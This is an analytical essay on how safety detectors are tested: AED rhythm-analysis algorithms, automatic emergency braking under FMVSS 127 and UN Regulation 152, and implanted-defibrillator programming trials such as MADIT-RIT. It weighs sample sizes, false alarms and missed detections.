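An automated external defibrillator (AED) picks up the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), through two pads on the chest and checks it for two rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and move no blood. In rapid ventricular tachycardia, they beat too fast to fill properly. According to *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters*, one of these is the first rhythm seen in 10% to 30% of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Most other patients have asystole, a nearly flat signal, or an organised rhythm without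 a pulse. A shock can't help these patients and may make their rhythm worse.

Rescuers usually have to stop chest compressions during the analysis because compressions distort the ECG. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) puts this pause at 8 to 20 s in current devices. It cites estimates that each minute of delay before the shock lowers the probability of survival by 10–12% without compressions and by 3–4% with them. The time available is therefore minutes, far more than for a braking car, but every second of analysis lowers the chance of survival.

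An AED also has a favourable base rate, because people attach it only to someone who has collapsed. Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010), in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, give the example of an AED with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among hospital adults with an apparent cardiac arrest, 23% of whom had a shockable rhythm, 96.4% of its shock recommendations would be right. An implanted defibrillator lacks this advantage, because it monitors a working heart nearly all the time.

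### The 1997 goals

The American Heart Association (AHA) published performance goals for these detectors in 1997, and manufacturers still test against them. Philips, for example, prints its results beside the goals and their lower confidence limits in a defibrillator manual.

| Rhythm | Minimum recordings | Goal | Lower limit, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 200 | Sensitivity above 90% | 87% |
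| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | Sensitivity above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | Specificity above 99% | 97% |
| Asystole | 100 | Specificity above 95% | 92% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 30 | Specificity above 95% | 88% |

Fibrillation is coarse if the signal's amplitude exceeds 0.2 millivolts. Slower ventricular tachycardia and fine fibrillation, which is weaker, count as intermediate rhythms. The benefit of a shock is uncertain for these rhythms, so manufacturers only have to report what the detector does.

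Krauthamer and colleagues, who worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say the goals differ because the risk and benefit of a shock depend on the rhythm. Normal rhythm has the strictest goal because a shock could disrupt a healthy heartbeat. *Deep Feature Learning for Sudden Cardiac Arrest Detection in Automated External Defibrillators* adds that a wrong shock may cause a cardiac arrest. A patient in asystole has no heartbeat to disrupt, but a shock still interrupts compressions. The goal for tachycardia is lower than for fibrillation, and one reason to accept this is that some patients with a fast ventricular rhythm still have a pulse.

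The samples are small for the claims they support. A detector that truly recognises only 87% of coarse fibrillation has roughly a one-in-ten chance of scoring above 90% on 200 recordings. With 100 normal rhythms, the lower confidence limit for specificity is 97.7% even if the detector makes no errors. Showing 99% specificity at the same confidence would take 230 normal rhythms without an error.

IEC 60601-2-4, the international safety standard for defibrillators, uses the same two sensitivity goals as the AHA but sets a single specificity goal of 95% for all non-shockable rhythms together. This single goal is much easier to meet. A detector that wrongly recommended shocks for 10 of 100 normal recordings but made no errors on 200 other non-shockable recordings would score 96.7% and pass, although it would fall far short of the AHA goal. The standard lists the kinds of rhythm a test set must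 contain but sets no minimum number of each, and it requires manufacturers to report the share of shock recommendations that were correct. Both the AHA and IEC goals apply to signals free of interference, so meeting them is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a rescue where someone keeps touching the patient.

### A few seconds of clean signal

In *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Krasteva, Didon and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly accuracy recovers once compressions stop. They used 2017 recordings from Paris firefighters' AEDs and trained three neural networks to decide whether to advise a shock from the latest 5, 10 or 15 s of ECG. Each network made 26 decisions, one second apart, from 15 s before the AED's regular analysis began until 10 s after it began. The test set contained 6,397 episodes from 1,334 patients,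 none of whom were in the training data.

With the 10 s network, sensitivity for fibrillation rose from 92–94.4% before the pause to 98–99% during it, and specificity for asystole rose from 92.2–94% to 98.2–99.8%. Most of the improvement came within about 3 s.

The clean seconds can fall anywhere in the window and can be split up. Rescuers stop compressions for a few seconds to give breaths, and the networks could use those gaps. With 1 to 2 s of clean signal, the 5 s and 10 s networks met the AHA goals for every rhythm tested. The 15 s network needed 2 to 3 s, because its specificity for asystole was only 85.7% during unbroken compressions. Lengthening the window to 10 s improved the detection of fibrillation, with little gain beyond that.

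The researchers made the task easier by leaving out episodes in which the rhythm changed between shockable and non-shockable, there was noise during the regular analysis, or the doctors disagreed. They also set each operating threshold where the sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest. Since about 6% of the recordings were shockable, this in effect treats a missed fibrillation as roughly 16 times as bad as an unnecessary shock. They justify the method by its use in earlier studies and give no medical argument for that ratio.

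The strength of the interference also matters. Jekova and Krasteva (2021), in *Optimization of End-to-End Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a similar network on signals recorded during compressions. When compressions raised the signal's power to more than about eight times that of the clean ECG, sensitivity for fibrillation was 74.2%. With weaker interference, it was 92.5% to 96.3%.

### Analysis during compressions: DEFI 2022

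A conventional AED checks the rhythm every two minutes, but fibrillation often returns within a minute of a successful shock. The French manufacturer Schiller sells an AED that checks for this sooner. It analyses 16 s of ECG during compressions and can act on the result once a minute has passed. If it detects a shockable rhythm, the rescuers stop compressions and the device checks 5 s of clean signal before it recommends a shock. Otherwise, compressions continue until the regular analysis at two minutes.

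Paris firefighters used this device in the DEFI 2022 study. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, compared the device's decisions in 285 patients with the judgement of three emergency physicians. Two of the researchers worked for Schiller.

| Stage | Fibrillation: sensitivity | Asystole: specificity | Other organised rhythms: specificity |
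|---|---|---|---|
| During compressions | 92.9% | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| During compressions, then confirmation | 91.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Standard analysis, clean signal | 100% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Overall | 94.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The 86.5% would fail the AHA goal if each error led to a shock. But both stages must agree before a shock, and the confirmation stage rejected all 72 false detections in asystole. The harm was an unnecessary pause, with a median length of 10 s, in 76 of the 271 patients analysed during compressions. The confirmation stage also rejected six cases of fibrillation that the first stage had recognised. The next analysis could still catch a missed case, so a miss usually meant a delay.

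The overall row is harder to interpret because the study enrolled only patients for whom the AED had recommended a shock at the first analysis. Patients whose fibrillation the device missed at that point never entered the study, which partly explains the standard analysis's 100% sensitivity. The overall sensitivity of 94.9% combines that result with the 91.4% from analyses during compressions, and the 91.4% is the better guide to the new algorithm. The enrolment rule also lowers the standard analysis's measured specificity, because it admitted patients with a false alarm at the first analysis and excluded those for whom the device had correctly advised no shock.

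The first stage alone is also a poor basis for comparing devices. Didon and colleagues compared their results for Schiller's algorithm with those of a rival from Stryker, which detected only 81.8% of fibrillation during compressions. After the pauses it required, the Stryker algorithm's sensitivity rose to 95.4%, higher than Schiller's. Both algorithms required a pause in just under 30% of analyses.

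### Bench scores and field records

AEDs store the ECG from each use, so doctors can later check the device's decisions in real emergencies. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reviewed 3,448 rhythms from cardiac arrests in Boston between 1995 and 1997. Specificity was 99.9%, but sensitivity was 81.0%, well below the AHA goal for fibrillation.

Of 130 shockable rhythms that received no shock, the reviewers attributed 55 to the device and 70 to its operators, and could not classify the other five. The published percentages imply about 684 shockable rhythms in total, so device errors caused about 8% to be missed and operator errors another 10%. Operators typically erred by moving the patient during the analysis or cutting it short. The review also counted fine fibrillation, which the AHA goals leave out and which the devices recognised less often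 than coarse fibrillation.

In *Evaluation Of A Shock Advisory Algorithm In An Automated External Defibrillator*, Gao, Liu and colleagues reviewed 1,619 uses of a later Philips device by four American emergency services between 2015 and 2017. They found a much higher sensitivity, with the device recognising 312 of 324 shockable rhythms (96.3%). It recommended a shock for only three of 2,205 non-shockable rhythms.

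Better technology may explain part of the improvement, but the two reviews also counted cases differently. Gao and colleagues, who worked for Philips, left 87 intermediate rhythms out of both scores. They also excluded 123 analyses in which the experts couldn't determine the rhythm or the device gave no recommendation. An analysis can end without a recommendation if a rescuer cuts it short, and in Boston this counted as an error if the patient needed a shock. If the 123 excluded analyses contained the same share of shockable rhythms as the rest, and each of those rhythms counted as a miss, sensitivity would fall to about 92%.

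A manufacturer improving its algorithm needs the device's own error rate. Someone deciding whether to put AEDs in railway stations needs to know how often a patient in fibrillation gets a shock, a figure that has to include operators' mistakes. A test on recorded cases can't measure this because no operator is involved.

The specificity results are more reassuring. Two independent reviews, about 20 years apart, each found that well under 1% of non-shockable rhythms led to a shock or a recommendation to shock.

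### How one neural network won approval

Older AED algorithms apply rules that engineers wrote, for instance about the signal's rate and amplitude. *Multi-layer perceptron neural network-based algorithm for automatic external defibrillator* (2025) argues that such rules struggle with borderline rhythms. The American company Avive uses a neural network instead. It applied for FDA approval in April 2021 and received it in October 2022 (FDA, 2022).

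The agency's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System* (2022), describes a database of more than 23,000 recordings, divided into separate sets for training, validation and testing. The final test used one recording per person, so similar signals from the same patient were not counted as independent evidence. The exact limits in the table come from the binomial distribution, which the zero-failure test also uses.

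| Rhythm | Recordings | Correct | Published lower limit | Exact lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse fibrillation | 274 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Rapid tachycardia | 101 | 99.0% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Normal rhythm | 137 | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Asystole | 105 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 288 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

A lower limit of 100% is impossible with a finite sample. It probably comes from a common approximation whose margin of error is zero when a test finds no errors. The mistake is harmless here because the exact limits still exceed the AHA's. It matters more in DEFI 2022, where Didon and colleagues also report a lower limit of 100% for normal rhythm, from 16 analyses. Even if those analyses were independent, the exact limit would be 87%, below the 97% in the AHA's table.

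In *Convolution Neural Network Algorithm for Shockable Arrhythmia Classification*, Shen, Freed and colleagues tested a neural network on 1,005 recordings, each 7 s long and labelled by three physicians from a pool of 18. The network had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%, and it took 0.38 s to produce an answer on the AED itself. When the researchers added artificial noise, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.999 to 0.871, depending on the type of noise. Under the worst noise, the network ranked a non-shockable rhythm above a shockable one in about 13% of pairs. The researchers call this performance robust, which overstates the results at the lower end of the range.

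The evidence for the detector was the test on recordings, and the approval didn't require a clinical trial of the network. Avive showed that its shock had almost the same electrical waveform as a Philips AED's, and relied on published trials to show that the shock works. In a separate usability study, 70 people tried the device on a simulated patient.

The approval conditions require the company to report returned devices and any safety alerts, and to summarise what it knows about individual uses. The suggested contents of that summary include whether shocks succeeded and whether the device malfunctioned, but not missed rhythms or wrong shocks. The FDA's record shows no predetermined change control plan. Such a plan would let the company make agreed kinds of changes to the network without a new application each time. Without one, the approved network at least stays tied to the one that was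 tested.

### What the scores leave out

How intermediate rhythms are counted can change a result considerably. Avive's network recommended a shock for 57 of 66 recordings of slower ventricular tachycardia. Its specificity across all the non-shockable rhythms in the table is 99.6%, which excludes those recordings, but would be 90.1% if they counted as non-shockable. That would be too harsh, because a shock may help some of these patients, but a buyer who sees only the headline figure wouldn't know that it excludes them.

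Developers can also let the detector decline to answer. Lim and colleagues trained a network to remove the effect of compressions from the ECG before an FDA-approved algorithm analyses it. The system filters the ECG in two stages and labels a case indeterminate if they lead to different decisions. Its reported sensitivity of 97.5% for fibrillation excludes those cases, which made up 3.6% of the total, or the equivalent of about 17 of the 464 patients in the test set. Only 72 of the 464 had a shockable rhythm. Declining to answer is sensible if the rescuers then pause compressions for a clean reading, but developers should report, alongside the score, how many patients with each rhythm had to wait.

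Lim and colleagues say that their system exceeds the AHA goals for every category. Its percentages do, but the test set had only 41 patients with fibrillation, 31 with tachycardia and nine with asystole, all below the AHA's minimum sample sizes. They mixed each patient's signal with noise from 40 real rescues, which produced hundreds of asystole recordings from the same nine patients. They set the noise at about twice the power of the heart signal, much weaker than the noise at which Jekova and Krasteva saw sensitivity fall sharply.

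The test recordings came from Defibtech, an AED manufacturer that employs two of the researchers. Avive and Schiller likewise used private databases, so outsiders can't rerun the tests or check whether the recordings were unusually easy. A shared test set would help. In *A new rhythm library for testing automatic external defibrillators*, Cummins, Stults and colleagues tested three early devices on one set of recordings and argued that such a library allows objective comparisons before clinical use but can't replace field trials. Public databases exist, but developers already train on them, and Siegel and colleagues found inconsistent labels when experts re-examined cases their network had got wrong. An assessor would do better with a set that an independent body keeps secret and renews, since developers could tune their detectors to a fixed one.

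Rare rhythms are the hardest gap to fill. Krasteva and colleagues found only 18 cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia among 13,570 episodes, too few to report a result. At that rate, collecting the AHA's minimum of 50 would take about 38,000 episodes. *Automated external defibrillator*, a field study of children in cardiac arrest, reported a sensitivity of 89% across all 85 shockable recordings, but this figure hides weaker results on the less common rhythms. The device recognised 71 of 73 cases of coarse fibrillation (97%), but only three of six cases of fine fibrillation and two of six of rapid tachycardia. If the six tachycardia recordings were independent, a detector that just met the 75% goal would recognise two or fewer only about 4% of the time. Six recordings are too few to conclude that the device falls short of the goal, but the result is a good reason to collect more, which manufacturers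 could do by pooling the ECGs that their AEDs already store.

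## Tests on the track: automatic emergency braking

Developers can test a defibrillator on the same recorded heart rhythm as often as they like, but to test a braking system on a track, someone has to drive a real car at a target that is safe to hit. Each trial takes much longer, so track tests involve far fewer trials.

### The American standard as a test

NHTSA issued its emergency-braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), in 2024. The rule's tests use a soft-covered dummy car and a pedestrian mannequin with jointed limbs, both built to look realistic on radar and on camera.

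| Target | Speed of the test car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with some manual braking | Day |
| Slower car | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with some manual braking | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Day, and some tests at night |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind other vehicles | 10–50 km/h | Day |
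| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

In the tests with manual braking, a machine presses the brake pedal too lightly to prevent the crash, and the system has to supply the remaining braking force. Testers can pick any speed within a range, which makes it harder to tune a car to a single test speed and also reveals unexpected gaps in performance. In earlier research by NHTSA, for example, two cars did better at 48 km/h than at 40 km/h.

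The night tests use low and high beams and cover only pedestrians. About 43% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in the dark, compared with 77% of pedestrian deaths, but NHTSA found that cars responded to the dummy car almost equally well by day and by night. It also argues that radar doesn't need light, and that a system that can detect a pedestrian at night could probably detect a car's tail lights.

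Tests in which the driver doesn't brake go up to only 80 km/h, because a failure at higher speeds could injure staff and wreck the equipment. The standard requires the system to brake for cars at up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h, but it doesn't set a minimum performance beyond the tested speeds. NHTSA calculates that a car braking at 0.7 g from 37 m away can stop from 80 km/h. From 145 km/h, the same braking would reduce the impact speed to 119 km/h and the chance of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%, but no test checks whether a car brakes this well at that speed.

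The system must also monitor itself and show a warning light when a fault or a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the standard. Snow packed over a radar counts as a malfunction, but a slippery road doesn't, because the car often can't measure it. Suppliers suggested simple tests, such as putting tape over the camera, but NHTSA left the details to its laboratory procedures.

Covering a sensor with tape would be a fairly easy test of malfunction detection. IIHS told the agency about a radar knocked out of alignment by a crash and a camera left skewed by a windscreen replacement. Neither fault triggered a warning. A good malfunction test should include a fault of this kind.

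### How much a clean run shows

Under FMVSS 127, any contact with the target is a failure, and the manufacturer has no right to a second attempt. If the testers choose to repeat a run, the car has to pass every time. NHTSA considers this fair because track conditions are close to ideal and the technology is mature. Avoiding contact also keeps the test car representative of the model on sale, since even a gentle impact can push a sensor out of alignment.

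The agency's tests show that a model's result can depend heavily on the number of runs. In 2023, NHTSA drove six new models at a stationary dummy car, usually five times at each speed. At 50 km/h in daylight, one model stopped in time on four runs and hit the dummy at 49.4 km/h on the other. In the dark, it again stopped on four of five runs and hit the dummy at 44.2 km/h on the other. The other five models stopped on every run at 50 km/h.

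The table shows the chance that each of two cars passes one test condition under several rules. One car has a true failure rate of one run in five, and the other one run in 20.

| Rule | Fails 1 run in 20 | Fails 1 run in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 80% |
| Five runs, all clean | 77% | 33% |
| Five clean runs out of seven | 99.6% | 85% |
| Two clean runs out of two or three | 99% | 90% |

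The five-out-of-seven rule comes from the New Car Assessment Program, the American government's consumer ratings, as it stood when the agency proposed the standard. The last rule comes from UN Regulation 152, under which testers run each condition twice and may repeat the test once if the car fails once. The regulation also limits failed runs to 10% of runs against a car target, so a car that failed one run in five at every speed would probably not be approved.

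For a single condition, then, one run is only a little stricter than the UN rule. The American standard is demanding because a car has to pass in so many conditions. If a full programme took 50 runs, a car that failed 1% of them would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of passing all 50, it would have to fail no more than about one run in 1,000. But 50 independent runs without contact would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6% in conditions like those on the track.

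The carmaker FCA, now part of Stellantis, asked why cars in NHTSA's tests passed some runs and failed others. The agency replied that manufacturers build systems to meet whatever threshold the tests set, and had not designed those cars for this standard. That explains many of the failures at higher speeds, because earlier American programmes tested stationary targets at no more than 40 km/h. The explanation is less convincing for the model that barely slowed at 50 km/h, because it also hit the target at 9.6 km/h on one run at 10 km/h.

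### Two tests for false braking

Two tests check that the car doesn't brake when it shouldn't. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate measuring 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. Such plates have caused problems for some sensors. In the other, the car drives along an empty lane between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart in the adjacent lanes. Testers run both tests with and without manual braking. The system fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration at any moment.

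Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by 9 km/h. The product-testing group Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero because passengers notice braking of that strength and it could distract the driver. NHTSA answered that weaker braking is hard to distinguish from the effects of wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. Those are reasonable grounds for the limit, but a car could brake at just under 0.25 g at every steel plate and still pass.

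The bigger weakness is the small number of runs. Suppose testers make 20 runs of 200 m each, 4 km in total, without a false alarm. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below 3 per 4 km, or 750,000 per million kilometres. Showing that a car brakes falsely less than once per million kilometres would take 3 million km without a false alarm, or 15 million such runs. Even at one false alarm per million kilometres, ten million cars each driving 15,000 km a year would brake falsely 150,000 times a year.

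That calculation slightly understates the value of the tests, which target situations known to cause trouble, but they remain weak evidence even when we count encounters instead of distance. Ten clean runs over the plate show that the car brakes falsely at fewer than 26% of plates. If a car meets a plate every 1,000 km, that allows up to 259 false alarms per million kilometres from plates alone. Getting below one false alarm per million kilometres would take about 3,000 clean runs, which still wouldn't test how the car responds to shadows, bridges or parked vans.

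The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, objected that engineers could program a car to pass any particular false-braking test, and that current sensors no longer have the weaknesses these two tests were designed to find. NHTSA concedes that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and keeps them to stop old faults from returning. They can serve that purpose, but their layouts are fixed and simple, and NHTSA itself remarks that manufacturers design to the threshold, which supports the suppliers' first objection.

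NHTSA considered two other ways to control false braking and adopted neither:

- Manufacturers would have kept documents showing that they followed recognised engineering processes, such as ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this, on the grounds that the best time to prevent false braking is during development. FCA argued that a standard should judge only the finished vehicle. The agency thinks such documents are useful but can demand them during an investigation.
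- Cars would have recorded important details whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than, for example, 20 km/h. Crash investigators wanted these data. Bosch replied that a recorder can't show whether the system's decision was reasonable, and Volkswagen said that this would usually take camera images, which most current cars can't store. The agency left the matter for a possible later revision of its rules on crash recorders.

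Rejecting the recorders was probably a mistake. Even without images, the number of strong automatic brakings per million kilometres is an upper limit on the number of false ones. A large fleet could establish that limit within days, which no realistic number of track runs could do. A simple count would also ease the privacy and storage problems, because it would need very little memory and no record of where the car had been.

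UN Regulation 152 relies more on documents. The manufacturer has to describe the system's design and safety concept to the Technical Service. It also has to explain how the system avoids false reactions in set scenarios, such as turning at a junction or following a curve past a stationary object, and support this with simulation, track or road data. The quality of this evidence depends on the assessor, who sees what the manufacturer chooses to present. But the evidence can cover many more situations than two track tests, and an outsider examines it before the car goes on sale. The UN approach is therefore better for false alarms, while FMVSS 127 is stronger on missed detections because it tests at higher speeds and does not allow contact.

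NHTSA also rejected simulation for its own tests because it has no validated simulator and would need access to manufacturers' confidential software. Manufacturers use simulation in development, so the agency may have less evidence about a car's false alarms than the manufacturer that certifies it.

### Acting earlier on weaker evidence

The manufacturers' main objection is that a ban on contact at high speed forces the system to decide to brake while the target is still far away. If a car brakes at 0.7 g and needs 0.3 s for processing and building brake pressure, it has to decide about 12 m from a stationary target when travelling at 40 km/h, but about 44 m away at 80 km/h. At 44 m, the target fills roughly a thirteenth as much of the camera image as at 12 m. Honda told the agency that when an object is distant, it covers fewer pixels, its measured position is less accurate, and small errors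 in combining camera and radar data matter more. The system might then mistake a car in the next lane for one in its own.

Honda gave the example of a car parked on the right-hand side of a road that bends left. From a distance, the car appears to be straight ahead. NHTSA replied that a system with good enough sensors can work out the shape of the road, and that it keeps receiving data as it approaches. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because a system that must decide at 44 m can't use data it would only receive at 20 m.

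Steering makes the objection stronger, because the time needed to swerve hardly depends on speed, while the time needed to brake rises in proportion to it. Moving 2 m sideways at 0.5 g takes about 0.9 s. A car braking at 0.7 g must start about 0.8 s before impact at 40 km/h and about 1.7 s before at 80 km/h. At 40 km/h, the system can wait until swerving is no longer possible, so it rarely interrupts a driver who already plans to avoid the obstacle. At 80 km/h, it has to brake about 0.8 s before that point, and some of those drivers would have steered around the obstacle.

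NHTSA doubts that swerving is often the safer choice, because it requires an empty lane alongside and a driver who can handle the car at speed. The agency adds that the standard doesn't say what the system must do once the driver starts to steer, so manufacturers can let steering cancel the braking. This helps drivers who have already turned the wheel, but a driver who intends to turn it half a second later would still get a nuisance alarm, in the form of hard braking with traffic behind.

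Bosch, which makes braking systems, reported that above about 75 km/h it had trouble consistently combining data from several sensors in time to avoid the obstacle. NHTSA relied on its 2023 tests to show that the standard was achievable. A Toyota Corolla stopped for the stationary target at every speed up to 80 km/h and passed every test with a car target at least once. But when both cars were travelling at 80 km/h and the one ahead braked, the Corolla hit it on three runs out of five. The tests show that a car can pass at these speeds, but Bosch's complaint was that it can't do so reliably, and the standard requires a car to pass whenever it is tested.

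Several manufacturers preferred a rule closer to the UN's, which bans contact with a car at up to 40 km/h and allows impacts at limited speeds when the approach is faster. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, proposed the same approach for pedestrians. Its proposal would ban contact at up to 30 km/h and, at higher driving speeds, allow impacts at no more than 25 km/h, which the group said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%. Mitsubishi noted that hitting another car at 10 km/h is about as harmless as no contact, and suspected that the ban was partly meant to save testers from rebuilding the target.

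NHTSA responded that hitting a person with a vehicle is unacceptable at any speed. It also had evidence that full avoidance was possible. In IIHS ratings of 2023 models, 33 of 194 pedestrian systems avoided the mannequin in every daylight test, and 12 of 114 did so in every night test. Those figures support both sides, since roughly five in six systems failed at least one daylight test. The agency didn't need most cars to pass already, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1972 that it may set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology.

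The dispute is about how to weigh misses against false alarms. The ban on contact heavily penalizes even a slightly late response, but the two false-braking tests impose almost no penalty for braking too readily. To discourage false braking beyond that, the agency relies on its power to order recalls and on manufacturers' fear of annoying customers. A manufacturer under pressure to pass would therefore be tempted to lower the operating threshold, since this helps in nearly every test in the standard.

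### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to postpone the deadline for meeting the standard from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. It did so because 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Agency head Jonathan Morrison said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had said that the standard was almost within reach for many manufacturers.

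The announcement gives no failure rates, so it's hard to judge how far short the cars fell. But inconsistent performance was to be expected from the 2023 results, in which cars usually stopped in time but sometimes didn't. The agency was too optimistic in 2024 because it gave too much weight to a single model passing each test at least once.

The proposal would also clarify how far a test speed may vary and add procedures to check that a car can detect its own malfunctions. NHTSA asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking, which the two track tests can't provide. Drivers' complaints of phantom braking are one source, but manufacturers' fleet records would be a better one.

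Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that manufacturers had been given more than five years to comply. It also found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

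The 90% figure is weak evidence that cars could meet the 2029 deadline, because most of those systems were built for easier tests. The deaths that a delay could allow are a stronger argument for keeping the deadline. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year. On that estimate, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths if no car met the standard early. The true figure should be lower, since some cars will comply sooner, and it could fall further if rushed systems caused crashes by braking unnecessarily. Estimating how much further requires the data that the agency is now requesting. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also urged the agency not to weaken the requirements themselves, which would do more lasting harm than a delay.

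Other organisations test situations that the standard leaves out. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported in November 2026 that the American Automobile Association (AAA) had run intersection tests on four 2026 models. Automatic braking prevented collisions in standardised scenarios, but AAA also found gaps in protection. FMVSS 127 has no test with crossing or turning cars. Commenters asked for a test in which a car turns left across oncoming traffic, but NHTSA said it didn't yet have the data to support tests for crashes other than rear-end ones.

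Commercial vehicles are another gap in testing. IIHS published new crash ratings for cargo vans and work pickups in October 2026. FMVSS 127 covers such vehicles up to a loaded weight of 10,000 pounds, but FCA observed that NHTSA's research had included none above 7,000 pounds. In FCA's data, heavier vehicles avoided the target less often. NHTSA replied that in its separate brake tests, large pickups slowed down faster on average than some small cars. If so, their brakes are probably not the problem, and an assessor should look first at how early their sensors recognise the target.

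## Randomised trials and field records of detectors in use

Bench and track tests measure how often a detector is right, but they can't show whether people are better off with it, because that also depends on how its actions affect them. For implanted defibrillators, researchers have measured this directly by randomly assigning patients to different detection settings and counting deaths.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

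An implanted defibrillator treats a fast heart rhythm if the rate stays above a set level for a set time and any further checks also indicate danger. It can give a shock or antitachycardia pacing, a burst of weak, fast pulses that may interrupt the rhythm. The rate and time settings are the device's operating threshold, and doctors can change them without surgery.

MADIT-RIT compared three settings in 1,500 patients who had received the device as a precaution. Their average age was 63, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012). The table shows how long the device waited before treating each heart rate, and the results over an average of 1.4 years. Inappropriate therapy is a false alarm, meaning a shock or pacing for a rhythm that didn't need it.

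| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| 200–249 beats per minute | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| 250 or more beats per minute | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups. Compared with the conventional group, the high-rate group had a hazard ratio of 0.21 for a first inappropriate therapy (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34), and the delayed group had a hazard ratio of 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40). For death, the hazard ratio was 0.45 in the high-rate group (0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 in the delayed group (0.30 to 1.02).

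The evidence on false alarms is very strong, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. By a simple calculation, four more deaths in the high-rate group would have made its advantage statistically insignificant, and the confidence interval for the delayed group already includes no effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the findings hypothesis-generating. Boston Scientific, which makes these devices, paid for the trial, though it sells the same device whichever setting performs better.

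Still, the trial gives no evidence that waiting longer caused any deaths, and patients with the higher rate limits didn't faint significantly more often. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors had originally chosen fast detection and low rate limits because they thought delay would lead to sudden deaths.

### Why a less eager detector did better

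Most false alarms come from fast rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, these rhythms accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. A shock can weaken the heart muscle, set off a new arrhythmia or lead to a blood clot.

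The settings that treated less readily also led to fewer appropriate treatments, which suggests that many slower ventricular tachycardias stop by themselves. Treating one of those is a nuisance alarm, because the patient gains nothing. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that ending an arrhythmia proves only that the treatment worked technically, not that the patient would otherwise have died. Counting every appropriate treatment in a field record as a life saved would have ranked the conventional setting first, although it had the most deaths.

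It is less clear which treatments caused harm, or whether treatment explains the deaths. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* found that patients died at 6.3 times the usual rate after an appropriate shock (3.13 to 12.75). Inappropriate therapy was also associated with higher mortality, but appropriate pacing was not. A failing heart both triggers shocks and kills patients, so these comparisons can't separate the harm of a shock from the harm of the illness that triggered it. After adjustment for shocks and pacing, patients with conventional settings still died at twice the rate of the high-rate group (1.06 to 3.71). The unadjusted ratio was 2.2, so the recorded treatments explain little of the difference, some of which may be due to chance.

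Other studies support the longer wait. ADVANCE III, another randomised trial, compared devices that required 18 fast beats out of 24 with devices that required 30 out of 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports fewer inappropriate shocks with the longer count and no increase in fainting. In PREPARE, an earlier study, less aggressive settings cut the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%.

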